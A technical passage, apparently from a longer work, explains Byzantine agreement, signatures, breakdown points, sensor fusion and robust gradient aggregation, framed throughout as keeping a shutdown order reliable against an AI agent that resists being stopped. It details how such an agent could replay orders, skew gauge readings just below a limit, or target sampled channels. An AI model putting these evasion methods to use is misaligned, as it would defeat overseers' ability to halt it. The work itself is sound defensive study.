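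The number of messages grows quickly with the number of faults to be withstood. Four processes send three messages in the first round and six in the second, for a total of nine. Seven processes need 156 messages to withstand two faults, ten need 3,609 to withstand three, and thirteen need 108,384 to withstand four.

Later protocols avoid this growth. Dufay and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI*, credit Berman, Garay and Perry with the first protocol that withstands as many faults while the number of bits sent grows only as *n*². Dolev and Reischuk showed in 1982 that no deterministic protocol, meaning one that makes no random choices, can achieve slower growth.

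The delay is harder to avoid. OM(*f*) takes *f* + 1 rounds, and every deterministic protocol that withstands *f* faults needs that many in the worst case. If each round takes six seconds, as in the earlier timing example, withstanding two faults takes 18 seconds, during which the agent keeps running.

### Validity needs fewer processes than agreement

Designers can choose *m*, the number of rounds of relaying in OM(*m*). The algorithm guarantees validity against *k* corrupt processes if *n* > 2*k* + *m* (Lamport and colleagues, Lemma 1). Each round leaves one fewer process to vote in the next, and the honest processes must still outnumber the corrupt ones in the last vote.

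With *m* and *k* both equal to *f*, the condition is *n* > 3*f*, the same as for agreement. With fewer rounds, validity can withstand more faults than agreement can. Consider ten processes:

| Rounds of relaying | Faults that agreement withstands | Faults that validity withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

With one round of relaying, an honest console and four corrupt programs, each honest program has five true reports out of nine. Without relaying, validity holds however many programs are corrupt, because each honest program follows the order it gets from the console. Relaying gives corrupt programs a vote on an order that the honest ones have already received correctly.

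The right amount of relaying therefore depends on which process is more likely to be corrupt. If the operators' console is well protected and the main danger is that the agent takes over some of the control programs, less relaying is better. If the agent might get into the console, or tamper with an automatic monitor that sends the order, the programs need to compare what they received.

### Signed messages

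A corrupt process can make the others disagree by lying about what it heard. Signatures prevent this. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge an honest process's signature or alter its signed messages without detection, and that anyone can check a signature. These assumptions do not protect the signatures of corrupt processes, which may share their signing keys with one another.

With signed orders, three processes can withstand one fault. Suppose a corrupt console signs "stop" for program A and "continue" for program B. Each program forwards its signed order to the other. Both then have two contradictory orders that only the console could have signed, which proves that the console is corrupt. They take the same action because they both apply a rule fixed in advance, such as halting the agent if the orders conflict. If B is corrupt instead and the console has signed only "stop",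 B cannot forge a signed "continue", so A follows the "stop" order.

With more faults, a corrupt process can withhold an order until the others have no time left to tell each other about it. Suppose the console and C are corrupt. The console sends a signed "continue" to A and B, and a signed "stop" to C. During the relay round, C sends the "stop" only to A. If the protocol ended there, A would see a conflict and halt the agent, while B would let it continue.

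The signed-message algorithm, SM(*f*), prevents this by running for *f* + 1 rounds and having each receiver sign any new order before passing it on. An order that first reaches a receiver in the last round must carry the signatures of *f* other receivers. If the source is corrupt, at most *f* − 1 receivers are corrupt, so at least one of those signers is honest and has already sent the order to every receiver that lacked it. In the example, *f* is two, so A has a third round to forward the "stop" to B. If C waits until the third round to reveal the order, it must carry a second receiver's signature, which C can get only by showing the order to A or B earlier.

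With signed messages, agreement is possible for any number of faults, though it is only meaningful if at least two processes are honest. The network also needs less connectivity, because a signed message needs only one honest path. Vaidya and Tseng (2026) report in *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs with Message Authentication* that the connectivity only has to exceed *f*, instead of 2*f*.

### When signatures still require an honest majority

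Signatures do not remove every bound on the number of corrupt processes, even with a time limit. Suppose each process has its own view of whether to halt the agent, and the result must be "stop" if all honest processes favour "stop" and "continue" if they all favour "continue". With four processes, two of them corrupt, the corrupt pair can follow the protocol while pretending to hold the opposite view. Signatures don't prevent this, because nothing is forged. The honest pair must still keep to its own view. If all four are honest but split two against two, each pair receives the same messages as in the first case and keeps to its own view, so the pairs disagree. Agreement under this requirement therefore needs *n* > 2*f*.

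The same bound applies when the processes must prove their decision to an outsider. Decentralized Thoughts (2021) explains that signed broadcast can withstand any *f* < *n* only if no such proof is required. Suppose the servers' power supply has its own controller, which did not take part in the protocol and queries the servers for their decision. The controller is like a single receiver with *n* channels, so it needs an honest majority.

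Dufay and Wattenhofer describe a common form of proof for these cases: *f* + 1 signed votes for the same value, at least one of which must come from an honest process. Such proofs are long, so sending them to everyone takes a lot of communication. Threshold signatures compress many signatures into one, but they require either a trusted dealer or a complicated joint procedure to create the keys. With ordinary signatures, earlier protocols that withstand any *f* < *n*/2 needed communication growing as *n*³. Dufay and Wattenhofer reduced this to roughly *n*<sup>2.3</sup>.

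One of their techniques uses the framing problem that prevents three processes from agreeing. An honest process accuses another only when it knows the other is corrupt. So if C signs an accusation against D, at least one of them is corrupt, though the other processes can't tell which. They can disregard both. If two of five processes are corrupt, this leaves three, of which at most one is corrupt, so any two matching votes among them must include one from an honest process.

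### What the signatures have to withstand

Lamport and colleagues distinguish random malfunctions from malicious intelligence. A broken processor is very unlikely to produce a valid signature by accident, even if the signature is only the remainder when the message times a secret number is divided by a large power of two. Designers need real cryptography against an intelligent adversary. Lamport later complained that most engineers had missed this distinction. They ruled out signatures because they thought them too much computation, and built systems with 3*f* + 1 processors when simple signatures and 2*f* + 1 processors would have been enough for random faults.

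An AI agent that acts to keep itself running does not fail at random, so signatures that protect only against random faults are no use here. Even with a perfect signature, anyone who has seen a signed message can send it again, so a corrupt process could replay last Tuesday's "continue" if it is identical to today's. Lamport and colleagues therefore add a sequence number to each message. The later discussion of agents that resist shutdown covers the larger question of whether a capable agent could obtain the keys.

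### Without a time limit

Signatures lower the number of processes needed only when message delivery has a firm time limit. Dwork and colleagues proved that without such a limit, agreement requires more than 3*f processes even if nobody can forge a signature. Their argument for three processes and one fault goes as follows.

Suppose A and B both favour "stop" and C is dead. A and B cannot wait for C forever, so they eventually decide on "stop". If B and C both favour "continue" and A is dead, they decide on "continue" for the same reason. Suppose instead that A favours "stop", C favours "continue", and B is corrupt. B behaves towards A as if it favoured "stop" and towards C as if it favoured "continue", signing both sets of messages with its own key. The network delays all messages between A and C, including those that would expose B, until both have acted. A therefore receives the same messages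 as if C were dead and decides on "stop", while C receives the same messages as if A were dead and decides on "continue".

With a time limit, A and C would have exchanged B's contradictory messages before deciding. Dwork and colleagues' proof covers networks that deliver messages on time only after some unknown moment, so an adversary who can temporarily slow the network can use this attack. They also gave protocols that work in such networks with 3*f* + 1 processes, with or without signatures.

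If there is no limit on how long messages can take, one possible crash is enough to rule out a guaranteed decision. Fischer and colleagues proved this for deterministic protocols by showing that some starting conditions leave both outcomes possible, and that messages can always arrive in an order that keeps both possible. *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, describes the critical moment, when the outcome depends on which message one server receives next and that server then stops responding. The other servers cannot tell whether it has crashed or which message it received.

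Protocols can avoid this problem by making random choices, because the adversary cannot arrange the delays in advance to suit choices that nobody has made yet. *Optimal Adaptive Multi-Valued Byzantine Agreement* (2026) gives a protocol for networks with no time limit on message delivery that tolerates any *f* < *n*/3 corrupt processes. It reaches a decision with probability 1, and the average number of rounds does not grow with *n*. A run can still take longer than average, which matters if a stop order has a deadline.

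### Shared wires and redundant inputs

The two control programs can get different orders even if they read from the same place, such as one database flag. Lamport and colleagues considered the equivalent in hardware, where several processors read an input from one wire. A faulty unit can make them read different values by sending a marginal signal, as described earlier. The processors can also disagree about an honest input if they read it while it is changing. Similarly, if the operators switch the flag to "stop" between A's reading and B's, A misses an order that B obeys. Lamport and colleagues concluded that processors can be sure of using the same value from a possibly faulty device only if they communicate among themselves to solve the generals problem.

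Adding more input devices does not remove the need for this step. The two programs at the start of this section had five monitors and still reached opposite decisions because they counted different reports. Agreement does not remove the need for redundant monitors either, because if the only monitor is broken, the programs can all agree on a meaningless reading. A reliable system needs enough monitors to outvote the corrupt ones and enough processes to agree on what each monitor reported.

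Not all engineers learned this quickly. In his note on the 1980 paper, Lamport says a former Boeing employee told him in 1997 that the company's passenger-plane designers had known about the problem since 1986 and allowed for it. According to the same account, the people working on Boeing's military aircraft and on the space station in the late 1980s and early 1990s did not understand it.

### Which threshold applies

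The table below combines these results with those for one receiver. In the rows for one receiver, *n* and *f* count channels. In the other rows, they count processes, including the source if there is one.

| | No signatures | Unforgeable signatures |
|---|---|---|
| One receiver, honest source, time limit | *n* > 2*f* | *n* > *f* |
| One receiver, honest source, no time limit | *n* > 2*f* with no deadline; *n* > 3*f* to decide on the first *n* − *f* reports | *n* > *f*, with no deadline |
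| Several receivers, one source that may be corrupt, time limit | *n* > 3*f* | *n* > *f* |
| Several processes, each with its own value, time limit | *n* > 3*f* | *n* > 2*f* |
| Several processes, each with its own value, no firm time limit (using random choices, or a network that eventually recovers) | *n* > 3*f* | *n* > 3*f* |
| Connectivity of the network, whenever several processes must agree | more than 2*f* | more than *f* |

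## Medians, means and breakdown points: when an aggregate fails and how far it moves before that

A stop order has only two possible values, so a corrupt channel can do little except reverse it or drop it. A corrupt sensor, however, can report any number, whether absurd or wrong by an amount that looks like ordinary measurement error.

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant, and five gauges measthe pressure in a tank as 96, 99, 101, 103 and 104. The control program takes the median, the middle reading in sorted order, and halts the agent if it exceeds 100. The median is 101, so the program should halt the agent.

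### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an aggregator is the smallest fraction of readings that an adversary must replace to push the result arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, trace the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis, and the version for a finite number of readings to work by David Donoho and Peter Huber in the early 1980s. Write *T*(*x*) for the aggregator's result on a list *x* of *n* readings, and let *y* be any list that differs from *x* in at most *f* places. The breakdown point is then

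(1/*n*) × the smallest *f* for which the distance between *T*(*y*) and *T*(*x*) has no upper limit.

The table shows how corrupt gauges that report a million affect three aggregators. The trimmed mean here drops the highest and lowest readings and averages the other three.

| | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 100.6 | 101 | 101 |
| 104 becomes 1,000,000 | 200,079.8 | 101 | 101 |
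| 103 and 104 become 1,000,000 | 400,059.2 | 333,400 | 101 |
| 101, 103 and 104 become 1,000,000 | 600,039 | 666,699.7 | 1,000,000 |
| Breakdown point | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |

Every reading contributes 1/*n* of its value to the mean, so one wild reading can move the mean any distance, and the mean's breakdown point is 1/*n*. A trimmed mean that drops *j* readings from each end removes up to *j* wild readings, whether they are high or low. If *j* + 1 readings are wild in the same direction, one of them stays in the average, so the trimmed mean's breakdown point is (*j* + 1)/*n*.

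The median is the most heavily trimmed mean. If the number of readings, *n*, is odd, it keeps only the middle one. If *n* is even, it averages the middle two, so corrupting half the readings is enough to move it arbitrarily far. In both cases, the breakdown point is ⌊(*n* + 1)/2⌋/*n*, where the brackets mean rounding down. An adversary who controls *f* readings therefore cannot break the median if *n* > 2*f*, which is also the condition for a majority vote to deliver an order.

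When no channel is corrupted and errors follow a normal distribution, robust aggregates are less precise than the mean. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2023), in *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, give the median's efficiency as about 0.64 of the mean's, so the median needs about 57% more readings to be equally precise. A trimmed mean that drops just under 7% of the readings from each end keeps 95% of the mean's efficiency, but its breakdown point is only about 7%.

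### The ceiling of one half

No translation-equivariant aggregator can have a higher breakdown point than the median. An aggregator is translation equivariant if adding the same amount to every reading adds that amount to the result, as it does for the mean, the trimmed mean and the median. Designers usually want this property because if they switch all the gauges to a scale that starts 14.7 units lower, every reading rises by 14.7, and the combined reading should too.

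The proof works by moving half the sample. Suppose an aggregator receives six readings (1.5, 1.8, 1.3 and the same three values again), and its result never moves by more than *M* when an adversary replaces any three of them.

1. Raise the last three readings by a large amount λ. The new list differs from the original in three places, so the result is still within *M* of the original result.
2. Now subtract λ from all six readings. The last three return to their original values, and the first three are λ too low. This list also differs from the original in three places, so its result is within *M* of the original result as well.
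3. The second list is the first one shifted down by λ, so its result must be exactly λ lower. Two numbers that are both within *M* of the original result can differ by at most 2*M*.

The adversary can choose a λ greater than 2*M*, so no such *M* exists. The argument works for any list of *n* readings, because if the adversary moves ⌊(*n* + 1)/2⌋ of them, the number left in place is no greater than the number moved. Rousseeuw (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, credits this upper bound to Donoho in 1982 and notes that it is sharp, since the median reaches it. The two lists play the same part as the two situations in the proof that four channels cannot withstand two corrupt ones, since either half of the readings could be the false half.

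A small change to one reading breaks this tie. Davies and Gather point out that if one of the raised readings is 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, the two halves no longer match. It is then easy to define an aggregator that shifts with the data and does not break down on that list, although the median still does. They also describe a more natural case, in which a small group of readings lies almost exactly on a straight line and the other 99% are noise, so a rule that searches for the line may find it. Rousseeuw answers that breakdown is a worst-case concept, so one list that breaks every such aggregator is enough. When an adversary picks the false values, the worst case is also likely, because an adversary who knows that the aggregator searches for a straight line can supply another line.

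### Known ranges and yes-or-no signals

The ceiling on the breakdown point applies only to estimates with the shifting property. Davies and Gather avoid it by computing any estimate, then replacing it with *n* if it exceeds *n* and with −*n* if it falls below −*n*. The result stays between −*n* and *n* even if every reading is false, so the breakdown point is 1. Prior knowledge about the range of possible values has the same effect.

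Real gauges have a limited range. If the dials run from 0 to 200, one corrupt gauge can move the mean of five readings by at most 40, so under the strict definition the mean never breaks down. Yet a shift of 40 is far more than an adversary needs to cancel a shutdown. An aggregator that always outputs zero never breaks down either. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses that example to show that resistance to faults is useless if the output carries no information.

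*Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (He, 2005) objects that a clipped estimator satisfies the mathematical definition of the breakdown point but violates its spirit. The paper describes the breakdown point as the smallest fraction of contamination that can make a result totally uninformative or unusable. What counts as uninformative depends on the task. A classification rule, for example, could count as uninformative when it does no better than a random guess.

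The breakdown point needs restating for yes-or-no signals. If "stop" is coded as 1 and "continue" as 0, the median of an odd number of channels is the value most of them carry, so it is a majority vote. No reading can go to infinity, and an adversary can only do harm by switching the result between 1 and 0. A useful breakdown point for these signals is therefore the smallest fraction of channels that can change the result.

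In this version, unlike the original, the number of channels an adversary needs depends on the readings. If all five channels would truthfully carry "stop", the adversary needs three of them to change the result. If they would split three to two, it needs only one. Honest gauges often disagree about whether the pressure is above 100, whereas copies of an order start out identical.

### Wrong answers below the breakdown point

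Suppose the adversary controls the two gauges that should read 103 and 104, and sets both to 0. The readings are now 0, 0, 96, 99 and 101, so the median falls from 101 to 96 and the shutdown does not happen. Only two of five gauges are corrupt, which is below the median's breakdown point of three in five. The median's guarantee still holds, since it is finite and equal to an honest reading, but the decision is wrong.

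One corrupt gauge would have been enough, because if the gauge that should read 104 reports 0, the median is 99. A report of 98 would have the same effect and would pass a check for implausible values.

There is a general rule for how far the median can move. Put the true readings in order as *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*</sub>, with *n* odd, and let *m* = (*n* + 1)/2 be the middle position. After an adversary replaces any *f* of them, the median lies somewhere from *x*<sub>*m*−*f*</sub> to *x*<sub>*m*+*f*</sub>, because each replacement can shift the middle by only one place in the order. An adversary that picks the right gauges can reach either end. For the five gauges, this gives:

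| Corrupt gauges | Lowest possible median | Highest possible median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 101 |
| 1 | 99 | 103 |
| 2 | 96 | 104 |
| 3 | no limit | no limit |

How far the median can move depends on which gauges are corrupt. If the adversary held the two lowest gauges instead, the honest readings would be 101, 103 and 104, and no false values could bring the median below 101. The next section covers adversaries that choose their channels.

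By the same rule, corrupt gauges could keep the median from exceeding 100, and so prevent a shutdown, unless at least *m* + *f* gauges would truthfully read above 100. That means four of the five gauges if one may be corrupt, and all five if two may be.

Lamport and colleagues remarked that a few traitors can affect a majority vote among generals only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. That reasoning is more reasonable for opinions about a battle than for a safety limit. As the pressure climbs, the gauges pass 100 one after another, so they are nearly evenly divided for a period before every shutdown. An adversary can use that period to delay the shutdown. If the differences between the five gauges stay the same, two corrupt ones can hold the median at or below 100 until the lowest gauge passes 100, which is 5 units of pressure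 after the shutdown was due.

Designers can allow for the delay by setting the limit at 95, since with this spread two corrupt gauges can lower the median by at most 5. The lower limit causes more false stops, and the same two gauges could instead raise the median by up to 3, halting the agent when the true median was just above 92. Adding gauges also helps, because with nine gauges and two corrupt, the median stays between the third and seventh true readings, which will usually be closer together than the lowest and highest of five.

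Even the best aggregator can be moved before it breaks down. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) states that when an adversary controls *f* of *n* channels, any rule whose error never exceeds some fixed multiple of the spread among honest readings needs *n* > 2*f*. In the worst case, the squared distance between such a rule's output and the honest average is at least *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) times the variance of the honest readings.

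An example with five gauges shows why. Four read 100, one reads 110, and one of the five is corrupt. If the four matching gauges are honest, the honest readings all agree, so the rule must answer exactly 100. But the readings would look the same if the gauge at 110 were honest and one of the others were corrupt. The honest readings would then be 100, 100, 100 and 110, which average 102.5, so the answer of 100 would be off by 2.5. The variance of those four readings is 18.75, and 2.5² is a third of that, which matches the formula for *n* = 5 and *f* = 1.

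The unavoidable error is about 0.6 standard deviations of the honest readings when one of five gauges is corrupt, and 1.4 when two are. With two corrupt gauges, the error falls to about 0.6 if there are nine gauges in total and 0.3 if there are 21. Only just meeting the *n* > 2*f* threshold therefore protects a number much less well than a copied order.

### Fusing intervals

A gauge can also report a range. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, treats each sensor's output as an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working correctly. A gauge that reads 96 and is accurate to within 5 reports the interval from 91 to 101. Given *n* intervals, at most *f* of them wrong, the algorithm is:

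1. Count how many intervals contain each value.
2. Find the smallest and the largest values that at least *n* − *f* intervals contain.
3. Output everything between those two values.

A computer sorts the endpoints of the intervals and moves along the list, adding one to a counter at each lower endpoint and subtracting one at each upper endpoint, so it does not have to check every value.

At least *n* − *f* intervals contain the true value, so the fused interval must contain it too. Rushby verified this property with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (2002). If every sensor reports a single number instead of an interval, and *n* > 2*f*, Marzullo's algorithm gives the same output as a majority vote.

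A control program that uses intervals has to decide what "the pressure exceeds 100" means. For a relief valve that must open above a certain pressure, Marzullo suggests opening it if any value in the interval is above the limit, and accepting that it will sometimes open unnecessarily. For an action that is dangerous when the pressure is too low, such as injecting a catalyst, he would require every value in the interval to be high enough.

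The rule for the relief valve prevents the attack on the five gauges, provided that honest gauges are accurate to within 5. With true readings and *f* = 2, the fused interval runs from 96 to 106. When the two highest gauges report 0, it runs from 96 to 101, which is still partly above 100, so the program halts the agent. No attack on two gauges can block a shutdown once the true pressure is above 100, because the fused interval always contains the true pressure. False stops are again possible, since two corrupt gauges, helped by an honest gauge that reads 5 too high, can cause a shutdown at any true pressure above 90.

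### How wide the fused interval can get

The fused interval is useful only if it is reasonably narrow. Its greatest possible width changes when *f* reaches a third of *n* and again when it reaches half:

| Corrupt sensors | Limit on the width of the fused interval |
|---|---|
| *f* < *n*/3 | The width of some correct interval |
| *n*/3 ≤ *f* < *n*/2 | The width of some interval, which may be a corrupt one |
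| *f* ≥ *n*/2 | None |

When half the gauges are corrupt, say two of four, the algorithm keeps any value that at least two intervals contain. If both honest gauges report 99 to 101 and both corrupt gauges report the same range around a million, the fused interval stretches from 99 to about a million.

Rushby called the limit for the middle range "not particularly helpful", because a corrupt sensor can report an interval as wide as the adversary wants. In *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion*, Ivanov, Pajic and Lee proved a tighter limit: when *f* < *n*/2, the fused interval is never wider than the combined width of the two widest correct intervals. Each endpoint of the fused interval lies in more than *f* intervals, so at least one of those intervals is correct. All correct intervals contain the true value, so at most two of them, overlapping at that value, cover the whole fused interval.

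Suppose the true pressure is 100, two honest gauges report 97 to 100 and 100 to 103, and a third, corrupt gauge reports 97 to 103. The algorithm keeps values that at least two intervals contain, so the fused interval is 97 to 103, twice as wide as either honest one. If a fourth gauge, also honest, reports 99 to 102, the algorithm keeps only values that at least three intervals contain, and the fused interval shrinks to 99 to 102. With one corrupt gauge in four, *f* is below a third of *n*, and the fused interval is as narrow as an honest gauge's.

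The fused interval can also change abruptly. Suppose four gauges, at most one of them corrupt, report 95 to 101, 98 to 105, 99 to 104, and 104.1 to 108.1. The fused interval is 99 to 101, because only those values lie in three of the intervals. If the last gauge's reading drops by 0.1, three intervals also contain 104, and the fused interval jumps to 99 to 104. Rushby warns that such a jump could jolt the machinery that the program controls. He recommends an alternative by Schmid and Schossmaier, which runs from the (*f* + 1)th largest lower end to the (*f* + 1)th smallest upper end. It gives 99 to 104 in both cases. A small change in the readings never changes it by much, and its worst-case width equals that of Marzullo's interval.

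All these guarantees assume that only a limited set of sensors is faulty. Marzullo notes that a sensor may fail briefly and then recover, so a program could, by bad luck, read each sensor while it was wrong. He proposes taking all the readings within a period so short that no more than *f* different sensors fail during it.

### An attacker who sees the other readings first

In many vehicles and machines, sensors take turns sending their readings over a shared wire, and every device on the wire can read them all. Ivanov and colleagues studied an attacker who controls some sensors and uses the other sensors' readings to make the fused interval as wide as possible.

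The control program limits what the attacker can send. Each sensor's known precision fixes the width of its interval, and the program discards any interval that does not overlap the fused one. An attacker who has seen all the honest intervals can calculate the most damaging false reading that still overlaps. An attacker who has to send earlier must often guess on which side the remaining honest intervals will fall, and in general no strategy is best for every case.

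The order in which sensors send their readings can affect the width of the fused interval. Ivanov and colleagues compared sending the most precise readings first with sending them last. With three sensors, one of them under attack, and intervals 5, 11 and 17 units wide, the fused interval averaged 10.8 units when the most precise sensor went first and 13.6 when it went last. In every combination they tried, sending the most precise readings first produced a fused interval at least as narrow on average.

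They also simulated a convoy of LandShark robots, which rescue injured people and carry cargo in hostile areas. Each robot had four speed sensors: two wheel encoders with intervals 0.2 mph wide, a GPS receiver with a 1 mph interval, and a camera with a 2 mph interval. The target speed was 10 mph, and a safety program took over if the fused interval went outside 9.5 to 10.5 mph. The attacker controlled at most one sensor at a time.

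| Order of sending | Runs in which the interval went above 10.5 mph | Runs in which it went below 9.5 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Most precise first | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 5.72% | 5.97% |
| Most precise last | 17.42% | 17.65% |

One corrupt sensor in four is below every threshold in this section, so the attacker's success depended entirely on what it had seen before it sent its reading. An agent whose job includes reading the plant's sensor data would have the same advantage over the five gauges, since it could calculate the false value that would bring the median just below the limit.

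Ivanov and colleagues proved that an attacker who takes over the least precise sensors cannot make the worst case any worse than with no attack. Taking over the most precise ones is enough to produce the worst result possible for that number of corrupt sensors. They recommend that sensors that are hard to tamper with send last, so that the attacker doesn't see their readings in time to use them.

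### Readings with many dimensions

Some channels carry vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The main example is distributed learning, in which many computers, called workers, train one machine-learning model together. In each round, every worker uses its own data to calculate a gradient, a vector that shows how to adjust each of the model's parameters. A server averages the gradients and uses the result to update the model. As with the gauges, a single corrupt worker can move the average any distance.

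Yin and colleagues replaced the average with a coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of the workers' first numbers, then of their second numbers, and so on. They also studied the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. Each coordinate keeps the breakdown point it would have alone, but errors below that point add up across coordinates. If the adversary can shift every coordinate by 0.1, then by Pythagoras's theorem the whole vector moves by 0.1 × √*d*, where *d* is the number of coordinates. This is 0.2 for four coordinates and 100 for a million.

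Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, call an aggregator weak if its error limit grows with the dimension *d* and strong if it does not. Strong aggregators usually work by filtering. The server finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, removes those furthest out along it, and repeats this until the remaining variation looks normal. Filtering can detect many small shifts that are invisible in any one coordinate, because together they form a large shift in a single direction.

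The median can be more accurate than filtering in low dimensions. In *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that the error due to corrupt workers grows as (*f*/*n*) × √*d* for the median and as √(*f*/*n*) for filtering. Ignoring constants, the median has the smaller error when *d* is less than *n*/*f*, or about 100 dimensions if 1% of workers are corrupt. A pressure reading has one dimension, so a median suits it well.

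Breakdown points can also fall in higher dimensions. The coordinate-wise median depends on the choice of axes, so rotating a map can change which point it picks. Designers may want an answer that moves with the data under any rotation, stretching or slanting of the axes. Rousseeuw proved that if such an aggregator also stays well inside the cloud of readings, its breakdown point is at most ⌊(*n* − *d* + 1)/2⌋/*n*, provided the readings have no special alignment. For five sensors that each report a position on a map, this limit is 2/5, compared with 3/5 for the coordinate-wise median, so the aggregator can withstand at most one corrupt sensor instead of two.

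### Small lies in distributed learning

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small, coordinated changes to gradients work better than large ones for attacking distributed learning. These changes are hard to detect because they fall within the natural variation between honest workers. Early defences assumed that an attacker would have to send gradients far from the honest ones.

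Suppose 24 of 50 workers are corrupt. If they all send the same value for some parameter, and two of the 26 honest values are higher, the corrupt value is the median. With normally distributed values, about two of the 26 honest ones will be more than 1.4 standard deviations above the average, so the corrupt workers can pull the median about that far. They do not need to see anyone else's gradients, because they can estimate the average and the spread from their own data.

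In their experiments on image classifiers, corrupting about a fifth of the workers did serious damage under every defence they tested. The attack could also plant a backdoor, which makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. Of these defences, Krum did worst at keeping the models accurate. It uses only the gradient closest to its neighbours, and the corrupt gradients were close enough to the centre for Krum to select one.

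Plain averaging held up better than any of the defences when the attacker tried to ruin the model's accuracy. If 24% of workers are each off by 1.5 standard deviations in the same direction, the average moves by only 0.36 standard deviations. But plain averaging has no protection against a single worker that sends an enormous value, and Baruch and colleagues note that an attacker could assign one corrupt worker to do this in case the server has no defence.

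Schroth and colleagues later tailored the false values to each aggregator using its sensitivity curve, which shows how much one extra reading moves the result. For the mean, the curve keeps rising as the reading becomes more extreme. For a trimmed mean, it rises only until the aggregator starts to discard the reading, so the most damaging false value lies just inside that point. The small errors accumulated over many rounds, and every aggregator they simulated eventually failed.

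Strong aggregators withstood such attacks at first, but they were too slow for large models. The time needed to find the direction of greatest variation grew roughly as *d*³, where *d* is the number of parameters, so a million parameters required about 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Practical versions therefore cut each gradient into short pieces and filtered each piece separately. Choudhary and colleagues attacked every piece at once with a shift close to the largest that filtering allows. The errors of the pieces added up, as the errors of single coordinates do under a median, and the trained models became nearly useless.

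Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, introduced RandEigen, which removes the need to cut gradients into pieces. It uses a fast randomised search for the direction of greatest variation, and its running time grows almost in proportion to the amount of data. It requires no advance estimate of how much honest gradients vary. It withstood all ten attacks they tried, including the one by Choudhary and colleagues. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) adopted it as the state of the art a few months later. The proof requires that fewer than one worker in 12 is corrupt, although the method still worked in experiments with one in five. Both figures are well below the one half that a median of single numbers can withstand.

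Work in 2026 has also given simpler methods stronger guarantees. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. MultiKrum averages several well-placed gradients instead of using one, as Krum does, and practitioners generally prefer it. When *n* > 3*f*, though, the squared error of its most robust setting can be at least four times the lower bound for any aggregator. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean to models in which only *s* of the *d* parameters matter. The error for the trimmed mean grows roughly as √(*s* log *d*) instead of √*d*. For a million parameters of which ten matter, that is about 12 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

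Corrupt workers keep some influence under all of these methods. Yin and colleagues proved in 2018 that when *f* of *n* workers are corrupt, no method can guarantee an error smaller than σ × (*f*/*n* + 1/√*n*), up to constants and logarithmic factors, where σ is the typical error of one honest worker. Adding workers shrinks the second term but not the first if the same share of the new workers is corrupt. With 10% corrupt, the first term stays at 0.1σ however many workers there are. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might achieve its purpose through errors this small, without moving the average far in any single round.

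## Choosing which channels to corrupt, and when

An agent that wants to keep running can study the channels before it corrupts any of them. A *static* adversary fixes its targets in advance. An *adaptive* adversary picks them as it watches the system run, and a *mobile* adversary moves from target to target.

### When the choice makes no difference

A majority vote over five channels works no matter which two are corrupt, so an adversary gains nothing by searching for the weakest pair. Waiting for the right moment doesn't help either, because taking over the console halfway through a protocol has the same effect as controlling it from the start and having it behave honestly until then.

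Dufoulon and Pandurangan (2025) note in *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* that static and adaptive adversaries are also equivalent against a deterministic agreement protocol, because the protocol uses no randomness.

The adversary's choice can still affect how much damage it does within the limits of a guarantee, as it did with the median of the five pressure gauges.

### Reading a random sample

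Suppose the company keeps copies of the current order on 100 servers, 20 of which are corrupt. Reading every copy takes too long, so the control program picks nine servers at random and follows the majority.

A static adversary chose its 20 servers before the draw, and every set of 20 gives it the same chance. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The probability that exactly *j* of the nine servers are corrupt is

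C(20, *j*) × C(80, 9 − *j*) / C(100, 9).

Adding this up for *j* from five to nine gives 0.0147, so the sample has a corrupt majority about one time in 68. An adversary that can see which servers the program has picked, and take them over before the program reads them, needs to corrupt only five servers to get a majority.

| Servers read | Chance of a corrupt majority if 20 were corrupt before the draw | Servers an adversary needs if it sees the draw in time |
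|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.5% | 5 |
| 21 | 0.015% | 11 |
| All 100 | 0 | 50 |

Sampling therefore works well against an adversary that must choose its channels before the sample is drawn, but badly against one that can react to the sample. The sample has to stay secret until the program has read it, or the program has to finish reading before the adversary can act. Some models specify how quickly the adversary can act. In *Beyond Leaderless* (2026), a machine becomes corrupt either at once or a fixed delay after the adversary starts to attack it. *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary* (Efron, 2026) describes "late" adversaries, which see everything that happened up to some number of rounds ago. If the program reads its sample within that many rounds, a late adversary has no advantage here over a static one.

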